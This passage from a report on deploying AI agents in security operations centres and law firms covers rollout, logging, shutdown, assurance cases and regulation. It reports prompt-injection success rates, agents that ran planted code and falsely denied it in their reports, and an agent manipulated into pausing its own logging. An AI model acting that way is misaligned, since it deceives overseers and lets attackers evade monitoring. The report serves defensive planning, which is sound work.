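The team can next let the agent recommend decisions, then let it close one low-risk type of alert, and only later add other types. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, a small group of experienced analysts used the agent first, and their feedback led to two changes. The Australian Signals Directorate advises giving agents more access and independence gradually, and taking them away after failures.

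At each step, analysts should recheck a random sample of the alerts that the agent closed. If they check 300 and find no attacks, up to 1% of the closed alerts could still be attacks, by the same 3/*n* rule. An agent that closes 10,000 alerts a month could therefore miss up to 100 attacks a month, so a clean sample of this size is not enough reason to stop checking.

### Retesting after an update

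Earlier test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and settings that was tested. In Anthropic's web browsing tests, 0.93% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 without added safeguards, compared with 29.7% against the more capable Claude Mythos 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards turned on, none succeeded against either model. Switching models or turning off a safeguard can therefore greatly change how vulnerable a system is to attack.

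Results don't carry over between tasks either. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

An update can also improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted prompt injection about as well as Opus 5, or better, in every test it includes. But in agentic coding and computer-use tests, the new model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Customers can't count on suppliers to publish this much detail. In a comparison of four developers, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts.

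Small changes matter too. One of the two changes at the university SOC affected only the layout of the agent's reports, but in Nakajima's tests a change in the style of the request could determine whether an attack worked.

Before an update goes live, the team should repeat the accuracy tests and every attack that has worked before, then run a new round in which testers can adapt their attacks. It should next run the updated system alongside staff for a short period. The team should keep the old version available in case it needs to go back. If the supplier can replace the model, the contract should require enough notice for the team to run these tests first.

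### What to log

The log should record the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, which model version ran, and who approved each call. The gateway and other software outside the agent should write the log, because an agent's own account of its actions is unreliable.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted files with the names of ordinary code libraries, so that programs would load the planted files instead. Agents ran the planted code in 62 trials but mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. Three of those 13 reports falsely denied that the code had run, in one case after it had run 19 times. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agents had shown awareness of the risk somewhere in their work, so ignorance does not fully explain the omissions.

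A full log can also collect client secrets, passwords and personal data from every system the agent reads. The team can reduce this danger in several ways:

- Software removes passwords and access tokens before it writes an entry.
- The main log holds a document's identifier, version and digital fingerprint, while the text stays in its original system under the original permissions.
- A separate encrypted store keeps copies of outsiders' emails and web pages, which the attacker might delete or change.
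- Each entry follows the access rules of its case and expires on schedule, unless a lawsuit or investigation requires the team to keep it.
- The system records everyone who reads the entries.

### Planted cases and signs of manipulation

After launch, the team should keep mixing test cases with known answers into the live work. Ten independent attack cases a week would reach 59 in six weeks. One person on duty should know which cases are tests, so that nobody shuts down a real account because of one. The team can also leave a made-up phrase in a restricted file, like the one that tests an ethical wall, and set an alarm to go off if the phrase appears in an answer or a web request.

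Several changes can be signs of manipulation:

- The agent suddenly closes more alerts about one sender, address or customer.
- Its summary gives a different username or network address from the log.
- It tries to use a tool on something unrelated to the case.
- It says it will do one thing and does another.
- It asks to delete records, or stops reporting on a source that is still active.

The last sign matches an account that Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, gave to the French technology site Clubic. According to Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, intruders put an instruction in a web request to stop an unnamed company's agent from logging their address for ten minutes. The agent followed the instruction, and a later message contained an instruction to resume. This would be a real case of an attack mostly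 demonstrated in researchers' tests, but it is one executive's account. A simple program would reveal such a gap by comparing the number of requests the web server received with the number in the agent's log.

All of these signs can have innocent causes, so an alarm should first stop the agent from acting and send its cases to analysts, who can then look for the reason.

### Shutdown and incident response

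The person on duty needs permission to stop the agent without waiting for a manager, and a written list of events that require stopping it. With such a list, OpenAI's on-call staff might have stopped the test before the Hugging Face break-in.

Stopping an agent means blocking its credentials and tool calls at the gateway, since an agent under an attacker's influence may ignore a request to stop. Alerts the agent has not finished must stay open, and the security operations centre needs a plan for handling them by hand, including which to leave until later if there are too many. Teams should practise this before launch and after major changes.

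If someone may have manipulated the agent, the team can follow this procedure:

1. Stop the agent's actions, but keep its machine, memory and logs for the investigation.
2. Save the hostile text, the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls and the exact versions of the model and instructions.
3. Search for the same text elsewhere. Reopen every case the agent handled since the text arrived, and list the data it could have disclosed.
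4. Replace exposed credentials, reverse harmful changes and correct any reports or court filings that relied on false output.
5. Have lawyers decide who must be told, including clients, regulators, insurers, the supplier and anyone who received false intelligence. A law firm may also have to tell an opponent or a court if a protective order covered the data. Military staff may have to report through classified channels.
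6. Fix the cause, add the attack to the permanent tests, and run the agent beside staff again before returning its permissions.

Notification can't wait until the investigation is finished, because some laws and contracts set deadlines that start when the organisation learns of the breach. Before launch, the team should list these deadlines and whom to contact. Its first notice should separate what it knows from what it is still checking. According to LLRX, a lawyer's duties of confidentiality, supervision and communication still apply when an agent causes the disclosure, and the central questions will probably include whether the lawyer limited the agent's authority, monitored it and responded properly after discovering the problem. A firm will struggle to answer those questions without dated test results and logs.

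## Building an assurance case for a deployment

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Test results and logs help a firm answer questions after an incident, but somebody also has to decide before launch whether they justify going live. The assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

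*Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes an assurance case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the assistant can't send anything outside the firm". The evidence might be a record of a test program failing to reach an outside address. The argument explains why that record supports the claim. The argument in this example has a gap, because the program never tried to load an image in the chat window, which could also send data outside the firm.

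An assurance case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long built such cases for systems whose boundaries and likely failures they know well. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems lack this stability, because their behaviour varies with the prompt and their risks change with further training, new surrounding software or a new setting. A case for a language model therefore has to list the conditions it depends on, and it is no longer valid when one of them changes.

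A certificate confirms that an auditor checked an organisation or product against a fixed list of requirements. A supplier questionnaire records the supplier's own answers. Both can serve as evidence, but neither covers how a particular law firm has set up its folders, which documents its lawyers upload or what they do with the output.

An assurance case should also contain the best objections to its own claims. The project team usually writes the case and usually wants to launch, so somebody outside the team should write the objections and judge the answers.

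### A worked case for contract review

Suppose a law firm wants an assistant for supply agreements worth up to $2 million. The firm will use it only when the other side has edited the client's own standard terms, so that ordinary comparison software can list every change, including changes in hidden text. The assistant receives the edited draft and the standard terms, explains each change and suggests a reply. It displays its answer in a window that blocks outside images and links. It can't search other files, edit the draft or send anything. The firm keeps the client's list of acceptable compromises out of the system.

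The top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for a first review of these drafts. The firm defines "acceptably safe" to mean that the assistant has no route for sending client information to anyone except the deal team and two named suppliers, and that lawyers using it miss fewer than 5% of important changes.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strongest objection | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
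| The assistant can't send client information out | The inventory lists no outbound channel, and test programs and planted images failed to reach an outside server | A lawyer may copy its suggested wording into the reply, which the other side will read | The wording contains a secret that someone typed into the chat |
| Only the deal team and two suppliers can read the documents | Contracts with both suppliers, and a made-up phrase in another client's file that never appeared in an answer | The firm can't inspect the suppliers' computers | A supplier suffers a breach or breaks its contract |
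| Lawyers using the assistant miss fewer than 5% of important changes | They missed 2 in 124 past contracts, each with one important change | They may have read more carefully because they knew it was a test | They miss more when they are busy |
| They still notice important changes when a draft contains an attack | They missed 1 in 93 drafts with planted text | The testers may not have thought of the best attack | A new attack works |
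| The firm will notice faults and can work without the assistant | A fixed model version, monthly test contracts and a practice day without the assistant | The supplier could change other software without changing the model | A fault affects several deals before the next test |

The claims about outbound channels and suppliers cover disclosure. The two test results cover missed changes. If the contracts are independent, each result is just good enough to put the miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The claim about faults is included because the other evidence applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test.

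In the first test with planted text, testers hid text in the drafts that led the assistant to describe a lower limit on damages as standard wording. The assistant's comment appeared beside each change, and lawyers accepted that description in 9 of 60 drafts, although the comparison software had correctly listed the change. The firm then altered the screen so that lawyers must mark each change as important or unimportant before the comment appears. It repeated both tests with new contracts and got the results in the table. The new screen takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

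Without such a test, the firm might have written "a lawyer reviews every change" and treated the risk as covered. The European standards body ETSI does not accept that statement alone. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires anyone who relies on human oversight as a risk control to design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work.

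Lawyers may read more carefully during a test, and the firm can only partly address this. It can slip a contract with a known change into ordinary work each month, but twelve contracts a year are too few to measure a 5% miss rate. The firm should also have lawyers review a similar set of contracts without the assistant. A 5% limit is an improvement if they miss 8% on their own, but it may be worse if they miss only 1%.

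### Adding email access

Three months after launch, the lawyers ask the firm to connect the assistant to the deal mailbox so that it can read the client's instructions and send comments to colleagues. The assurance case no longer holds, even though the model, suppliers and contracts are the same.

The claim that the assistant can't send information out is now false. Before the change, the only text from outsiders was the draft, and the assistant had no outbound channel, so there was no path for an automatic leak. With the mailbox, outsiders can write to two sources and the assistant has one outbound channel, which makes two paths. A leak could also expose more, because the mailbox contains the instructions and compromises that the firm had kept out of the system.

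The accuracy results don't carry over either, because the lawyers were tested on a system that read only two documents. An email could now falsely claim that the client has already agreed to a lower limit on damages. The assistant might repeat this in its comment, and comparison software can't catch a false statement about what the client wants.

Giving the assistant read-only access to the mailbox would be safer, but the firm would still need a new assurance case. A hidden instruction in the draft could make the assistant work a client's secret into its suggested wording, and a lawyer might copy that wording into the reply. The firm would have to test how often lawyers notice the secret.

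The assurance case should list the changes that suspend it, so that nobody has to work this out under deadline pressure. For this assistant, they would include a new model version, tool or source of documents, a different kind of contract, and any change to the steps a lawyer takes before seeing the comments. The system's administrators also need the list, since they will receive any request to make such a change.

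### Who accepts the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen measures are in place. An assurance case that lists no residual risk is incomplete, because prompt injection still has no complete fix.

The person who accepts the risk needs an estimate of its size. If the firm reviews 400 drafts a year and 40 contain an important change, then at a miss rate of 5%, nobody would notice the change in two contracts a year. At the rate in the first test, about 1.6%, the firm would expect one such miss roughly every 19 months. The $2 million limit on the contracts keeps the possible loss from each miss within a known range.

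The person who signs the assurance case should be someone who can stop the project and will have to answer to the clients if it goes wrong, such as the partner in charge of commercial contracts. The head of IT can confirm that the network test took place, but shouldn't accept a risk that falls on clients and the lawyers who advise them. If several people each sign for one part, the firm may find that nobody accepted the risk of the whole deployment.

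The partner's statement could read: "I accept that lawyers may overlook an important change in about two contracts a year, and that a breach at a supplier could expose these clients' documents. This acceptance ends on 30 June 2027, or earlier if a condition in the case changes." The expiry date forces someone to look at the evidence again even if nothing seems to have changed.

A partner can accept a risk to the firm's money and reputation but can't waive a client's right to confidentiality, so the firm may also need the client's informed consent. If the partner refuses to sign, the team can narrow the use, add a safeguard and test again, or abandon the project.

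### The Five Eyes guidance

The most prominent official advice on agents comes from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced the guidance on 1 May. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories and use "privilege" to mean what an agent may read or do.

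| Category | What can go wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more permissions than its task needs | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, not only the user's |
| Design and configuration | The set-up leaves a gap | An agent checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who takes over one of its components can keep using them |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or obeys an attacker | An insider asks a software-updating agent to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
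| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an outcome | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

A team can use these categories to look for missing claims. The contract-review case includes little about structural risk, which is reasonable for a single assistant with no tools but would be a serious omission for a group of agents.

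Other evidence also supports much of the agencies' advice, such as minimal permissions, isolation and gradual deployment. The agencies also recommend that other systems refuse any agent whose cryptographic identity isn't in a register, and that a person review any request to delete logs. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and that the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. They also advise organisations to arrange regular outside reviews of systems with extensive permissions, and to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

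The agencies also recommend weaker measures, such as injection filters and agents that check one another's work. They write that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. An assurance case is therefore stronger when its most important claims rest on limits in ordinary software, such as the lack of an outbound channel, rather than on a model's score in an attack test.

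Taken literally, the agencies' advice to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" rules out an agent that reads emails that employees report, searches a client's files or analyses intercepted messages. The advice may not apply to the contract assistant in the worked example, which is hardly an agent because it follows fixed steps and has no tools. If it had access to a mailbox and could decide what to read and send, it would be an agent, and the advice would rule it out because its task is plainly sensitive.

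The document doesn't apply this rule consistently. Its conclusion advises organisations to deploy agents in stages, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that other tasks may follow. It also recommends human approval and temporary credentials for high-impact actions, though an agent confined to low-risk work would rarely need either. The guidance can reasonably be read as making low-risk work the default and requiring good evidence to go further. But the rule includes the word "only", which a lawyer or regulator may quote after an incident. A team that uses agents for higher-risk work should acknowledge in its assurance case that it is departing from the rule's wording, and explain why.

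### What refusing automation costs

In the same month, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, which is much more encouraging for security teams. The agency argues that relying heavily on manual work makes it hard to investigate threats and keep coverage consistent. Attackers also use AI, which shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its first use in an attack. The agency describes a hypothetical SOC where software sorts alerts and shows analysts the most urgent ones so they can respond faster, but it gives no miss rate for this example.

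The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its support in a 24 July statement about the Hugging Face break-in, calling agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and encouraging organisations to keep adopting AI. It advised them to begin with lower-risk uses and to extend an agent's independence and permissions as their assurance improves. This advice is close to the conclusion of the joint guidance but hard to reconcile with the word "only" in that guidance.

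Defenders who favour automation can point out that a SOC without an agent also misses attacks. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a month, ten of which are real attacks, and its analysts have time to read 7,000. If the attacks are spread evenly, three are among the 3,000 alerts that nobody reads. An agent that read those alerts with a 5% miss rate would pass on an average of 2.85 attacks a month. At AIDA's false-escalation rate in ALERT-BENCH, it would also add about 35 false alarms, or nearly nine hours of work at 15 minutes each.

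In this arrangement, the agent does not need the ability to close alerts or disable accounts. If an attacker manipulated the agent into ignoring an alert, the alert would go unread, as it would have without the agent. The agent still reads confidential data, so the team has to close the agent's outbound channels. An attacker could also try to flood analysts with false alarms.

The argument is much weaker if the SOC also gives the agent the 7,000 alerts that analysts used to read. An analyst might have caught any attack the agent misses in those alerts, and planted text can now make things worse than before. The argument is also weaker for the law firm, because its lawyers already read every contract. They would continue to do so without the assistant, although the firm would lose hours and perhaps some clients.

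Even in its more favourable guidance, the agency limits independent action to steps that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It also warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations don't show how a tool will perform in a real environment, and tells organisations to test tools in their own. Its suggested questions for vendors include who is accountable when the AI makes an error, how the product discourages analysts from trusting it blindly, and what happens to security work when the AI part fails.

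### What standards and certificates check

A supplier may offer certificates and reports instead of such tests. Each can support part of an assurance case, but none establishes that a particular assistant is accurate or resists attack in a particular firm.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security practices for AI systems, from design to disposal | Maximum error or attack success rates |
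| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI, including policies, roles, and risk and impact assessments | Whether one model gives correct answers or resists injection |
| SOC 2 report | A supplier's controls for security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | The customer's own settings, and usually the quality of the model's output |
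| NIST's work on agents | Proposals on agent security, identity and common standards | A finished test that a deployment can pass |

ETSI sets out 13 principles and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). An organisation that runs an AI system must keep an inventory, grant only the permissions the system needs, test it before deployment, and have an incident plan. It must also repeat evaluations on any released model it intends to use. ETSI recommends independent security testers but does not require them. The organisation must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so it could comply without reading them.

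The standard lets each organisation choose controls according to its risk tolerance and their cost, and states that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk. Two organisations could therefore both follow it and accept very different miss rates. The government news service Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing the document for assessing conformity. A buyer should ask any supplier that claims to meet the standard who checked the claim and what criteria they used.

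An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the part of the organisation in its stated scope, which may not include the product being sold. Auditors check whether the organisation identifies AI risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems. A company can do all this and still sell a tool that misses contract changes, although it should be better at finding and fixing the fault.

Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a supplier's controls on one date. A Type 2 report is more useful because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often several months. In the contract-review case, a Type 2 report could strengthen the claim about who can read the documents. The firm would need to check whether the report covers the AI service as well as the supplier's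 older products, what exceptions the auditor found, and which subcontractors the report excludes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its current work on agents in January and February 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on secure agents that can work together, and asked for information on how to secure them. NIST also invited comments until 2 April on a paper about agents' identities. These consultations may lead to useful standards, but they are not themselves standards that a supplier can be certified against.

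### Independent assessors

An outside assessor can look for problems that a team has overlooked or would prefer not to find. The assessor needs the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions that staff will use, along with the inventory, the logs and the results of failed tests. In the contract-review example, an assessor who saw only the final results would not know that lawyers had accepted false comments in 9 of 60 drafts. A law firm can protect its clients by giving the assessor a copy of the system that is identical except that it contains invented deals instead of real ones.

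The work requires someone who can write attacks and adapt them after each failure, and a contract lawyer who can judge whether an omitted change matters. An auditor who can confirm that a policy exists may have neither skill. Assessors can also cause harm, as the errors in Irregular's test environments showed, so the firm should check the assessors' network controls before they begin.

The organisation being assessed usually pays the assessor, and an assessor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. The person who will accept the risk should therefore commission the assessment, agree a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and receive the full report directly from the assessor. A client or insurer could commission it instead, which would give the assessor a different incentive. But if every client commissioned its own assessment, the organisation would spend much of its time on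 repeated tests.

California has begun to regulate AI auditing. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one on how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law and another, AB 1405, on a public register of AI auditors. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering.

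Registered auditors must give the audited organisation a signed and dated report. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with the organisation during the audit, and an earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions.

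The law may not apply to most of the assessments discussed here. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing a 2025 draft, described a covered audit as one that state statute requires an independent auditor to carry out. If the final definition is similar, a law firm that voluntarily hires someone to attack its contract assistant won't need a registered auditor. The official summary also covers fees, disclosures and independence but no examination of technical skill, so buyers will still have to check whether an auditor can do the work.

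### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on what a system is for. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. The law firm in the example would normally be a deployer. ETSI notes that an organisation running a system can also become a provider if it changes the system.

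| Use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Alert triage and threat intelligence | Usually not high-risk, since the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cyber security from the critical infrastructure category |
| Monitoring employees' behaviour for insider threats | May be high-risk, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers |
| A law firm's contract review and legal research | Usually not high-risk |
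| Helping a court to research and apply the law | High-risk, as is similar use in alternative dispute resolution |
| Use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act |

A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and report serious incidents. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell workers before using the system on them. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table.

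Some duties apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI produced it. It does not have to do so if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A security company that publishes threat reports automatically could fall under this rule, while one whose analysts edit and approve each report probably would not. A separate duty to make sure staff know enough about the AI they use began in February 2025, but the European Commission later proposed weakening it, so a deployer should check the amended text.

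A use outside the high-risk list can still break other laws. The contract assistant processes names and other personal data, so European data protection law applies to it now, as do the lawyers' duties of confidentiality. The assurance case should name the people responsible for meeting those duties and include evidence that they have done so.
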